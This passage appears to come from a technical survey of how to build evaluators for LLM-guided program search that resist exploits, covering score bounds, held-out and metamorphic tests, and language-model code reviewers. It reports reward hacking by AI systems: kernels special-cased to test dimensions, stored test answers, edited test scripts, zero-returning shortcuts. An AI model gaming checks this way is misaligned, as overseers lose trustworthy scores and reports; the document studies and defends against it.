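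Google Cloud calls a strict correctness test the primary defence against gaming. A wrong candidate receives a failure score, however fast or efficient it is. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four of five tests, and gradual penalties even for hard constraints. Partial credit helps the search improve programs that are nearly correct.

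The two recommendations conflict if the evaluator adds the parts of the score together. For example, if the score is the share of tests passed plus the speedup, a correct program with a speedup of 1 scores 2, while a program that fails one test in five but has a speedup of 2 scores 2.8. The evaluator can avoid this by giving only correct programs a positive score and scoring the rest between −1 and 0, according to how many tests they pass. The failing program then scores −0.2, which still gives it credit for being nearly correct but ranks it below every correct program.

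Strict conditions can reject valid answers. For example, an overlap check with zero tolerance can reject circles that only touch. Google Cloud suggests testing the evaluator with deliberately broken functions before the search begins. For the packing task, these functions could return overlapping circles, a negative radius, only 25 circles or NaN.

### Repeated runs and fixed seeds

Google Cloud advises running each candidate twice on the same input and checking that the outputs match. This catches programs whose score depends on a lucky random choice, and some that behave differently after the first call. The second run should use a new process, because otherwise a program could store its first answer and return it again. Repetition does not expose an exploit that works every time, such as the enlarged circles.

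Many legitimate programs give different outputs on each run. Some search at random, and others keep improving their answer until time runs out, so their results depend on how busy the computer is. Of the 90 final programs in Peng and colleagues' bin-packing and scheduling experiments, four tuned their parameters within a time limit. On re-evaluation, one of the four scores changed by less than 0.001 and the other three stayed the same. A check that requires identical outputs could reject such programs, so for this kind of search it is safer to compare scores and allow a small difference.

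If the evaluator generates test cases at random, Google Cloud recommends fixing the seed, the number that determines the random sequence. The evaluator then tests every candidate on the same cases and always gives the same program the same score.

A fixed seed also lets the search adapt to those particular cases. Suppose 1,000 bin-packing rules are equally good in general, but their measured waste on the fixed cases has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The best-scoring rule will appear to save about 0.32 points, and running it again with the same seed will reproduce that saving exactly. Unlike a lucky time measurement, this advantage passes to the rule's descendants, because it comes from a match between the code and the test cases.

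Using new seeds for every evaluation would remove the lasting advantage but make comparisons noisier, since each candidate would be tested on different cases. A compromise is to change the seed occasionally and rescore the population each time. In a run of 1,000 candidates with a population of 100, three changes would add 300 evaluations, or 30%. Google Cloud recommends testing the winners on held-out data after the experiment. This makes the final result more reliable but comes too late to affect which parents the search selects.

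The seed also has to stay secret. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the agents knew how the evaluator generated its bin-packing cases, but not the cases themselves. Three attempts to reconstruct hidden cases from the returned scores, by trying different seeds or other methods, all failed. In one run, an agent claimed to have found the right seed, but only 1.1% of the item sizes that seed generated matched. The sizes were whole numbers from 20 to 100, so guessing would match about 1 in 81, or 1.2%. A familiar seed such as 42 is much easier to find this way than a long random number.

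### Impossible scores and runtimes

An upper limit on the score can reveal a fault even if nobody knows how the program works. For the packing task, the limit follows from the area of the square, which valid circles cannot exceed:

π(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. Therefore

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆)² ≤ 26(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 26/π,

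and the sum of the radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score proves that something is wrong with the output or the evaluator. This catches the scores above 10^10 from the Vesper runs immediately.

A score below the limit does not show that a packing is valid. A program could start from a valid packing whose radii sum to 2.636, enlarge every radius by 0.009 (about 9% of the average radius), and score 2.87, which is still below the limit. The false record of 2.6353 is even further below it.

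A tighter limit would catch more faults, but it needs a sound proof. Equal circles can cover at most about 90.7% of the plane, and using this figure instead of 100% would lower the limit to 2.74. But circles of different sizes can cover more, so this argument does not rule out a score above 2.74. Such a score could justify a closer look at a candidate but not an automatic rejection.

Very short runtimes can be suspicious for similar reasons. Google Cloud warns that a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer. Such a program can easily evade this test by running more slowly. A legitimate program can also be that fast if it uses a simple formula, and a stored list of circles is a good result when the designer only wants a circle packing. For GPU kernels, the minimum runtime the hardware allows is a firmer limit.

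## Testing on inputs the search has not seen

A program that stores the answers to its test cases can pass all of these fast checks, because its outputs are valid and its code need not use anything forbidden, but it usually fails on new inputs. *Lineage Is Memory* includes a task in which a Python function converts durations such as "1h 30m" to seconds. The search uses 24 durations, and the LLM sees up to four of its failures at a time, with the correct answers. After six rounds, a candidate could contain a table of all 24 answers and score 100%. The experiment keeps another 24 durations out of the search and runs only the final winner on them, once, and the table would fail on nearly all of these.

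### Four kinds of test

The held-out durations use the same formats as the originals, so they are new inputs from the same distribution. Such inputs expose stored answers and constants that suit only the visible cases. They miss faults that occur only on inputs outside that distribution. For example, if no duration in either set exceeds 24 hours, a function that fails only on longer durations passes every test.

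To find that fault, the designer can change the distribution, for example by adding durations of several years. Input length is often convenient to change. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, gave an LLM 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule, such as whether a number is prime, and chose the best of the programs it proposed. They tested this program on inputs much longer than the examples. The LLM's programs often still worked because they contained the actual rule. Neural networks trained on the same tasks often fitted the examples but failed on longer inputs. The new inputs must still belong to the intended task, or the test will reject legitimate programs.

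New inputs also need correct answers, and a trusted reference, usually a slow program that is easy to verify, can supply as many as needed. A reference can also help when a task has no single correct output. In the earlier task of ordering transactions, some programs scored well by leaving most of them out. For six transactions, a reference can try all 720 possible orders. If a candidate's schedule finishes sooner than the best of these, the candidate must have skipped something. This check would still miss a program that skips transactions only in long lists, or one that makes the same mistake as the reference.

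Metamorphic tests check a relation that must hold between outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. For example, a duration function must return the same number for "90m" and "1h 30m". Bérczi's relabelled Latin squares were a similar test, since a general rule should not depend on the labels. These tests are easy to generate but can accept badly wrong programs, such as a duration function that always returns 0. Some plausible relations are also too strict. For instance, a good scheduling heuristic may return a different order when the same transactions arrive in a different sequence.

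### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, and the evaluator draws n independent test inputs from the same distribution. The program passes all of them with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, 300 tests detect the fault about 95% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If it is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests. With 24 held-out cases, a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 79% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a program that passes n tests is probably wrong on fewer than 3/n of inputs, but only a proof can cover every input.

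The formula applies only to inputs from the distribution that the tests sample. Suppose a function fails on half of all durations longer than a year, and such durations make up one input in 100,000. Then e is 0.000005, and detecting the fault with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 tests. If the designer instead draws a tenth of the tests from durations longer than a year, each test has a 5% chance of exposing the fault, and 60 tests are enough. Tests that never include such durations cannot expose the fault, however many are run.

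This is the main argument for changed distributions, but the designer has to guess where the faults might be. Ordinary edge cases, such as zero, negative numbers and very long inputs, are a sensible start.

### How selection uses up a held-out test

The formula also assumes that somebody chose the program before drawing the tests. A search produces many programs. If 1,000 candidates are each wrong on a different 1% of inputs, about 49 of them will pass 300 tests, and a designer who accepts any program that passes will accept a faulty one. With N candidates, the chance that at least one passes is at most N(1 − e)^n. To keep this below δ, the designer needs roughly

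n = ln(N/δ)/e

tests. For 1,000 candidates, δ = 5% and e = 1%, that is about 990, so a thousand times as many programs need only about 3.3 times as many tests.

This calculation still assumes that the test results have no influence on which programs the search writes. When they do, one safe approach is to count every program that the search could have written. Singhal and colleagues give a classical bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, a program of L characters that passes all m tests has an error rate of at most

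[L ln A + ln(2L²/δ)]/m,

where A is the number of characters in the alphabet. For 100 characters from an alphabet of 128 and δ = 5%, guaranteeing an error rate below 1% takes about 50,000 tests. The bound is very cautious, since an LLM would never write most of those programs, but it shows how expensive a guarantee becomes once the search can learn from the test.

A designer can instead limit the information the search receives. Singhal and colleagues used the held-out score to select the winning program but never showed it to the LLM. The winner's curse still applies to that score, so an unbiased estimate needs a third set of inputs, used in neither the search nor the selection. Srikanth and colleagues used their separate kernel tasks as such a set.

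Pelleriti and colleagues used the private contest tests only after each run had finished. They rescored every program that had set a new best public score during the run, not just the last one. Comparing the public and private scores can show when they began to diverge. If a designer then picks the earlier program with the best private score, the private tests are being used for selection.

The same thing happens more slowly when a designer looks at a held-out score, repairs the evaluator and reruns the search. After several rounds, the repairs may suit those particular inputs. The designer can avoid this by replacing the inputs after each round, which is easy if a program can generate them but much harder if people have to write or label each case.

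### KernelBench-Verified

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPU kernels on changed inputs and compared the results with those of PyTorch, the trusted reference. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each wrote five kernels for every problem in KernelBench, and the evaluation kept the fastest correct one. The models received no feedback and the only selection was among those five kernels, so this was not LLM-guided program search.

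Zhang and colleagues also corrected the baseline. KernelBench times PyTorch with its default 32-bit arithmetic, but recent NVIDIA chips can multiply matrices up to eight times faster in TF32, a slightly less precise mode that users can turn on with one line of code. A generated kernel that uses TF32 looks fast next to a reference that does not, so they turned it on for the reference too.

The original correctness test uses random numbers between 0 and 1. The new evaluator runs each kernel on four sets of inputs: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel must match the reference on all four, within a tolerance of 0.001. Tripled numbers can reveal overflow, very small ones can reveal rounding faults, and negative ones reveal shortcuts that depend on the sign.

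GPT-5.5 produced one such shortcut for ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. When the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test, the program returned it unchanged, which is correct if every number is positive. For any other dimensions, it ran a genuine kernel. The program appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. Negative inputs exposed the shortcut, but only because they had the original dimensions. Any others would have triggered the genuine kernel. Zhang and colleagues consider this exploit deliberate.

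Another reason they kept the dimensions fixed is that programmers often tune a kernel to one input size, so testing other sizes would reject legitimate kernels.

Some kernels failed the hidden tests because of ordinary bugs, so the number of failures is not a count of exploits. One kernel calculated a variance with a formula that is inaccurate for some ranges of numbers. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were tripled.

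With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. No other model did better. Most of the fall came from the new baseline. On chains of several operations, the new baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more for single operations, where they reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the new baseline lowered it to 0.90.

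| Problems affected | New baseline only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| Chains of operations | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Full models | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

The table counts a problem under "hidden tests" if at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden one. This happened on 35 of the 250 problems, or 14%. The share of individual kernels that failed could be much lower.

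The average speedups also leave out problems that a model failed to solve, so they are hard to interpret without the share it solved. A stricter test can even make a model look faster. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25. Many slow kernels failed the stricter test, and the share of problems solved fell from 99% to 83%.

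### The audit of 453 fast kernels

After these corrections, 453 kernels passed all four input sets and still beat the faster baseline. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, checked the code of each one, and both flagged the same six as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues reviewed these by hand, judged two to be legitimate tuning for a fixed size, and classified the other four, 0.9% of the 453, as real exploits.

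| What the kernel calculated | Speedup | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss over a large table | 8.3 | It matched labels to rows instead of columns, which hardly changes the average of a billion random results |
| Running product of a row of numbers | 4.3 | It stopped when the product reached zero, which happened early on the test inputs |
| Normalised summary of data clusters | 1.1 | It replaced a calculation with a constant that is correct unless a cluster is empty |
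| Output of a recurrent neural network | 1.02 | It started from zeros instead of random numbers, and the difference faded over 512 steps |

The label error shows that a large test can be less sensitive than a small one. With 32,768 rows and columns of random numbers, matching the labels the wrong way typically changes the average by about 0.00001, far below the tolerance. With ten rows and columns, the typical change would be about 0.04, and the test would catch it. Fixing the dimensions helped expose the ReLU shortcut but hid this fault.

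Two of the four verdicts are debatable. Once a running product is exactly zero, it stays zero unless an infinite or undefined value follows, so stopping early otherwise gives the correct output. The kernel's speed, however, does depend on the test inputs. Tripled inputs would make most of the products grow, so the kernel could rarely stop early. The evaluator would have missed this slowdown because it measured time only on the original inputs. In the neural network case, the reference itself starts from random numbers, so no kernel could reproduce its output exactly.

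The count may also be too low. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34 kernels, mostly over unusual values such as NaN. Claude alone flagged eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect algebraic simplifications whose errors stayed within the tolerance. They do not count these eight as exploits, but accepting an incorrect kernel is still a false acceptance.

For the four problems with confirmed exploits, they removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompt and had the models write new kernels, which did not use the same shortcuts. Removing these details from the prompt would protect a program search less well, because a mutation that happens to work only for positive numbers would still score higher if the tests used for scoring contained only positive numbers.

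### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

A gap between the optimised score and other metrics can also come from noise. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One search started from a known design, the attention probe, and evaluated about 2,500 designs.

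The weighted error on the final test data fell from 3.53% for the original design to 2.53% for the best evolved one. Kramár and colleagues say the test metrics improved less than they had expected from the gains in the optimised score. They attribute this to noise. A probe's performance depends partly on the random seed used in training, and they believe much of the large early improvement came from lucky seeds. To reduce the noise, they had the evaluator train each design with several seeds.

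The average also does not show that the evolved probe was worse than the original at detecting known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which were not part of the optimised score. The share it missed rose from 2.4% to 11.3%. On attacks placed in very long prompts, the evolved probe missed only 5%, compared with 88% for the original.

The improvement on long prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search had used feedback from some of the long-prompt data that was reserved for evaluation elsewhere in the study. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this contaminated the results much, since the evolved design also performed well on a different model and other datasets. In those tests, however, it only tied with the original attention probe, and none of them used very long prompts, so they neither confirm nor refute the improvement.

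For similar projects, they recommend starting with a short run and tracking several metrics that the search does not optimise. If those metrics lag behind the score, the designer should find out why before starting a longer run with more parallel workers. They also simulated a simplified search to estimate whether using more computing power to reduce noise was worthwhile. The advice is sensible, but each repair based on the extra metrics makes them a slightly less independent check, so the final result still needs a test that nobody has looked at.

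### Exploits that work on any input

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for generating jailbreaks. In early runs, it sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the server running the target model, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. Testing with new attack requests would probably not have exposed this flaw, because an extremely long prompt can crash the server whatever it asks for. The team fixed this by counting missing responses as failures.

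A larger test can even make an exploit look like a valid solution. The eviction rules in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* that discarded nothing also did well on the full benchmark, because keeping everything in the cache preserves accuracy on any text.

Other programs produce correct output but pass by a different unintended route, such as kernels that hide work from the timer or alter the timer. In three KernelBench problems, the fault was in the reference implementations, which return zero for every input. GPT-5.5 returned zeros directly and recorded speedups between 34 and 235. Zhang and colleagues found these problems by running every reference with three random seeds on each of the four input sets and checking whether the output ever changed. They removed the three problems because no input could distinguish a kernel that does the work from one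 that skips it.

New inputs expose a program only if it behaves differently on them and the evaluator can detect the difference. Stored answers and the ReLU shortcut meet both conditions, given suitable inputs, but slightly enlarged circles do not. The detection formula leads to the same conclusion if e is the fraction of inputs on which the evaluator reports a failure. For exploits like the enlarged circles, e is 0, so they pass with probability 1 however many tests the designer adds.

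## Reading the code with language models and people

An exploit that passes every test may still be easy to see in the code. For example, the packing program that slightly enlarges every circle needs only one extra line, and a reader who knows the evaluator's tolerance will see why it is there. Thousands of programs are too many for people to read, so many projects have a language model (here called the reviewer) read them, and people read only a few.

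### What the reviewer receives

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives its reviewer the problem statement, the finished program and a list of ways to cheat. The reviewer checks whether the program reads the test files, stores outputs for known inputs, recognises test cases or shows other signs of an exploit. It returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the code that supports the verdict.

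This reviewer never sees the tests. When one problem contained an incorrect test case, GPT-5 failed to flag two programs that exploited it, probably because the code looked like an honest mistake. A reviewer of packing programs would similarly need to know the evaluator's tolerance.

CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, evaluates AI agents. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving language-model reviewers more information: the full record of an agent's work, the score, the intended solution, and a list of known violations with examples of what does and doesn't count. Three models each give a confidence from 1 to 10 that the agent cheated and point to the relevant messages. CAISI counts a case if their average is at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

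According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. It also recommends starting with overzealous reviewers, for example by flagging every successful solution that differs from the expected one, and removing false alarms later. Both ideas are hard to apply in a search for new algorithms, because no intended solution exists and the reviewer would flag every discovery. The designer can still tell the reviewer which conditions the evaluator doesn't test.

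A list of known exploits can also narrow what the reviewer looks for. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study, therefore adds an "unknown" category to its reviewer's list.

### What happens after a flag

A flag can block a candidate, lower its score or send it to a person. CAISI mostly uses reviewers to choose what people should read, but suggests automatically marking violations as failures if they are common. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), another reinforcement-learning study, automatically penalizes exploits before running the code. If the reviewer detects one, such as submitting a randomly shuffled sample answer file, the program receives a reward of −0.5 and is never run.

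*JET* (2026) goes furthest by using a fixed language model as the evaluator. In its search for better agent programs, a new program replaces the current best only if the model gives it a higher average score. This allows search without an automatic test of the results, but a program that the model overrates wins just as one that exploits a faulty test would.

### Vesper

Ishibashi and colleagues built a reviewer into Vesper, their agent-based search for packings of 26 circles. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the packing problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper keeps candidates flagged as exploits out of the parent pool. The reviewer was always GPT-5.1-codex-mini, a cheap model, even when the stronger GPT-5.2-codex wrote the candidates.

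They ran each condition twice. The table gives each condition's best score from the two runs and the average number of candidates per run. In some runs, agents could also consult a record of past trials.

| Model writing the candidates | Record of past trials | Best score without review | Best score with review | Candidates without review | Candidates with review | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
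| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 452 | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63599 | 2.63110 | 742 | 568 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.63586 | 2.62721 | 110 | 101 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.63598 | 2.61232 | 90 | 87 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best result, so the table leaves out the stronger model's unreviewed scores above 10^10.

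In the paper's own figures, the stronger model's best score is the same with and without review in one comparison and lower with review in the other three, which does not support the paper's claim that this model did better with review. Discarding impossible scores afterwards, which costs nothing, gave a best result at least as good as reviewing every candidate.

The reviewer may still be useful. The stronger model reached 2.63599 in three of its four conditions, so the task may leave almost no room for improvement. The unreviewed searches may also have found their best packings before exploits took over the parent pool. On a harder problem, or with exploits whose scores look plausible, the simple cut-off might fail.

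Review also increases token use and reduces the number of candidates. Without the record of past trials, the stronger model's runs used about a third more tokens per candidate with review and produced a quarter fewer candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the weaker model's lower scores to this overhead. But with review the weaker model produced only 3% to 8% fewer candidates, so chance differences between runs seem a more likely explanation.

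They also claim that more capable models produce more exploits. The reviewer flagged an average of 26 or 92 candidates per run from the stronger model, depending on the condition, and none from the weaker one. They also mention 29 flags among 352 candidates (8.2%), which may describe one of the two runs. They do not report any human check of these flags. The weaker model reviewed its own candidates, so it could have missed exploits in them. However, its unreviewed runs never recorded a score above 2.636, so it probably didn't produce the crude exploits that the stronger model found. Two models on one task are too few to show that exploits increase with capability.

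### How often a flag is correct

Suppose that a fraction p of candidates are exploits. The reviewer flags a fraction s of the exploits (its sensitivity) and correctly passes a fraction c of the honest programs (its specificity). The share of flags that are correct is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

If 8% of 1,000 candidate programs are exploits, a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 72 of the 80 exploits and 46 of the 920 legitimate programs, so 61% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are exploits, the same reviewer flags nine of the ten exploits and about 50 of the 990 legitimate programs, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

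The share of candidates that a reviewer flags is therefore a poor estimate of the share that are exploits. If Vesper's reviewer had these error rates, its 7.8% flag rate would mean that about 3.3% of candidates were exploits and only 38% of the flags were correct. Its real specificity was probably higher, because it flagged none of the weaker model's roughly 376 candidates. A specificity of 95% would have produced about 19 false alarms. This makes the flags on the stronger model's code more credible, as long as the reviewer checked both models' code equally carefully.

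The effect of false alarms depends on whether flagged programs are discarded or read by a person. Discarding 5% of legitimate programs usually does a search little harm, unless the reviewer tends to reject the most original ones. A reviewer might wrongly reject code like AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program, with its "hallucination loss". A person who has to read 59 flagged programs to find nine exploits may give up.

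Reviewing only the highest-scoring programs helps because exploits tend to score high. If all ten exploits are among the top 50 programs, the same reviewer flags nine exploits and two legitimate programs, so 82% of its flags are correct. It also reads 50 programs instead of 1,000. However, an exploit with a modest score can have descendants before anyone reviews it.

A missed exploit can be worse than a false alarm. If a run produces 26 exploits and the reviewer independently catches each with 90% probability, the chance of catching them all is only 6%. An exploit that gets through can become the program the search most often selects as a parent. The reviewer would still reject most of its children, which slows the exploit's spread, but the search would waste much of its budget generating them.

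### EvilGenie

EvilGenie is a better test of reviewers because Gabor and colleagues compared them with other methods and with human verdicts. It covers single coding agents, not evolutionary search. Each agent had ten minutes to solve one of 154 hard programming-contest problems, and could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of the tests from the agent, up to ten per problem.

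Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which either rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex stored answers to the tests in 44% of these problems, compared with 0.7% of the 145 problems with sound tests. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the figures were 33% and 2.1%. A search would probably also favour exploits when legitimate solutions can't pass, so a sudden run of flagged programs may indicate faulty tests.

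On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors reviewing programs from Codex and Claude Code, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm, over a program with an adjustable parameter. But these programs included only four exploits, too few to show how reliable these three models are as reviewers. The much older GPT-3.5-turbo missed all four exploits.

GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 308 programs from the two agents, and nine of those were exploits. It wrongly flagged only 1% of the honest programs, but because exploits were rare, a quarter of its flags were wrong. It missed two exploits. (Gabor and colleagues report 12 exploits in total, but their error counts fit 11.) People checked only 27 cases, most of them flagged by an automated method and the others sampled from the rest. An exploit that every method missed would normally count as honest, so the true miss rate could be higher.

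Held-out tests were less precise. Across the sound problems, nine programs from three agents passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Two were exploits, four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and three were heuristics, which work on many inputs but do not solve the whole problem. Three more heuristics passed every visible and held-out test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

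File-edit detection found six runs on the sound problems in which Google's Gemini CLI deleted or changed the test script. Its solution was correct each time, so the edits broke a reasonable rule but did not produce a false score.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little to a good reviewer, though they could serve as a first filter that takes little compute. Contest programs are short and their tasks are precisely stated, so this conclusion may not hold for a thousand-line program. Gabor and colleagues note that METR, which evaluates AI models, found a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on more complex tasks, with about the same miss rate as GPT-5 had. METR also found that GPT-5 cheated in 2.3% of its runs. If cheating is that common, only about 30% of the flags from a reviewer with METR's error rates would be correct.

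### Exploits that are harder to recognise

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) obtained much worse results in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to invent records of coding sessions and to make the exploits subtle, and three software engineers checked the records. Of the 517 records kept, 268 contained an exploit.

The best reviewer, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one record at a time. The score averages the F1 scores for exploits and honest sessions, each of which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%, since the set is split almost evenly between exploits and honest sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed a large share of the exploits, so a reviewer can score low by being too reluctant to flag sessions.

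GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it compared several records at once. In a program search, every candidate can be compared with its parent. A reviewer could read the edit together with the change in the program's score and ask how the edit caused the change. Deshpande and colleagues did not test this comparison, and their artificial sessions may be harder to judge than programs that a search produces by accident.

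Reviewers identified mechanical exploits, such as changed tests, more easily than exploits that depend on the purpose of the code. They also excused some exploits because the user in the record had accepted the result, or because the agent had openly described its actions. Comments in a candidate's code could similarly lead reviewers to excuse an exploit, and a search would keep any comment that helped a program pass review. Removing comments before review is an easy precaution.

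### Why a reviewer's grade makes a poor score

In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade candidates in an OpenEvolve search for bijections. A bijection is a rule that pairs every object in one set with exactly one object in another, and mathematicians value it when it shows why the two sets have the same size. Most of the objects were Dyck paths, staircase-shaped paths on a grid that never cross the diagonal.

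The evaluator ran each program on all objects of a small size. It measured how much of the target set the program reached, how often two objects had the same partner, and how many outputs belonged to the target set. A program can get full marks by listing both sets and pairing their members by position, which gives a valid pairing but explains nothing.

The reviewer had instructions to score such programs 0. It also graded, from 0 to 1, whether the code matched its own description and whether the rule was simple and revealing. The final score was a weighted average of the test results and the reviewer's grades.

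When Brown and colleagues had the same model grade the same program repeatedly, the grades covered the entire possible range. No weight works well with a grade that varies this much. Suppose an honest program gets 0.8 from the tests and deserves 0.8 from the reviewer, while a listing program gets 1 from the tests and 0 from the reviewer. The honest program scores higher only if the reviewer's weight is above 0.2. But with a weight of 0.2, random variation in the grade can change the total by 0.2, more than the 0.16 the honest program would gain by becoming a perfect bijection. The search would then often choose a worse program because it happened to get a high grade.

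Brown and colleagues therefore think language models are more useful as filters that remove cheating programs than as scorers. A generous verdict from a filter can let a program through but can't rank it above a better one. If the verdicts are as erratic as the grades, the filter still makes mistakes, but repeated readings can reduce the number of mistakes. If each reading is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five readings is right 94% of the time. Repetition does not correct a mistake the model makes every time. In Deshpande and colleagues' tests, repeated verdicts from the same model agreed about 90% of the time, so the model probably repeated many of its mistakes.

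The reviewer's instructions also had a gap. Brown and colleagues told the models not to list all the objects, which stopped that exploit. But on an open problem about exchanging two properties of a path, its area and its "bounce", one program then calculated the area of the given path and searched through other paths until it found one with a matching bounce. Brown and colleagues write that a mathematician would immediately reject this program, which received a near-perfect score, because it is a search procedure and gives no insight into the structure of the paths. They recommend that an expert regularly inspect the best programs during a run.

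### What the mathematicians looked at

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes such inspection in practice. Over three months, 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for more than 2,300 experiments. Before each experiment, they could test the setup on a small scale while a "critique agent" compared it with known patterns that lead to exploits. The agent reviewed the evaluator rather than the candidates, so it could point out a missing condition before the search exploited it.

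The study calls the critique effective at finding common faults, but exploits remained common in the searches. In one search, a program defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. Another participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". The study didn't compare experiments with and without the critique, and it describes the evidence that its tools work as limited.

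The mathematicians judged a run mainly by the chart of scores, the mathematical objects that the programs produced, and plots of those objects. They rarely judged it by the code, because a search could produce tens of thousands of programs, many over a thousand lines long. Short summaries written by a language model were vague but helped the mathematicians decide which programs to read.

A plot can expose an exploit that is hard to find in long code. If a packing program redefined length so that 40 circles counted as 26, a plot of the output might show all 40. But a plot can't show small violations. If a unit square is drawn 1,000 pixels wide, circles that overlap by 0.0001 overlap by only a tenth of a pixel. The coordinates of the circles are more useful than a plot, because the mathematician can check them with separate code.

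Participants typically checked a run several times on the first day and then daily or less often. An exploit that appeared between checks could influence the search for days. Automated review covers the time between checks, even if a person makes the final decision.

### Disputed cases

People sometimes disagree about a program even when they all understand its code. In a study by Deshpande and colleagues, three engineers judged whether sessions contained an exploit, and their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Human verdicts are therefore an imperfect standard for judging a reviewer.

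Code written for particular input sizes is a common source of disagreement. Many legitimate GPU kernels use a fast method for one size and a general method for the rest. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes judging a kernel on every size that the task declares, not only the sizes in the benchmark. Under this rule, a kernel that works at the tested size but fails at others violates the task, unless the task declares only the tested size. The reviewer has to read both branches because the fault can also be in the fast one, as in GPT-5.5's false ReLU kernel, which was correct at every size except the one in the test.

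Lower precision is harder to classify from the code alone. Lin and colleagues counted it as an exploit, whereas Zhang and colleagues let the PyTorch reference use it too. A designer can remove this ambiguity by stating the permitted number format and numerical error. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) rejects kernels that change precision settings for the whole process. That rule makes sense even where lower precision is allowed, because such a change could also slow down the reference and make the kernel look faster.

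Even instructions to reviewers can be unclear about stored solutions. EvilGenie's prompt classes returning specific outputs for known test inputs as cheating, but recognising a test pattern and returning a precomputed answer as a possibly valid optimisation. The same program could fit both descriptions. A table of answers for small inputs is ordinary programming if the code also solves larger inputs.

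A language model may also reproduce a known solution from its training data. OpenEvolve solved the first of Brown and colleagues' bijection problems with a rule already in the literature. That is a success if the user needs a bijection, but weak evidence that the search can discover new ones. A packing program may also start from a published record and improve it. The result is a better packing, but comparing that search with one that started from a grid would be unfair.

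### Does the method count?

One view is that only the outcome matters, as it does for a designer who just wants a good packing, so reviewers cannot reject a discovery because its code looks strange. The outcome must still be right, which may require more than the evaluator tests. Gabor and colleagues recall that GenProg, an early system for evolving programs, was supposed to sort a list but returned an empty one, because the test checked only that the output was in order. That error is clear from the output, without reading the code.

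On the other view, the method is part of the task. In the bijection search, for example, the pairing was worth little without a rule that a mathematician could understand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* similarly argues that, in mathematics generally, an opaque program of a thousand lines can answer a question without adding any understanding. The method also matters when a program will run on new inputs, because it is evidence of how the program will behave on them.

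However, requirements such as "gives insight" are vague, and a reviewer may apply them inconsistently. The requirement "Do not search through all the paths" is narrower, but a reviewer can check it. If the designer cannot state a condition that can be checked, it seems safer to leave the method out of the automated review and let experts judge the few best programs.

NIST's *Background* to CAISI's work judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or meant to cheat. This is the right standard for deciding what a score measures, but intent can change once people see a surprising program. A team that rejects a winning program for a newly stated reason should apply that reason to the other candidates, including those it would like to keep.

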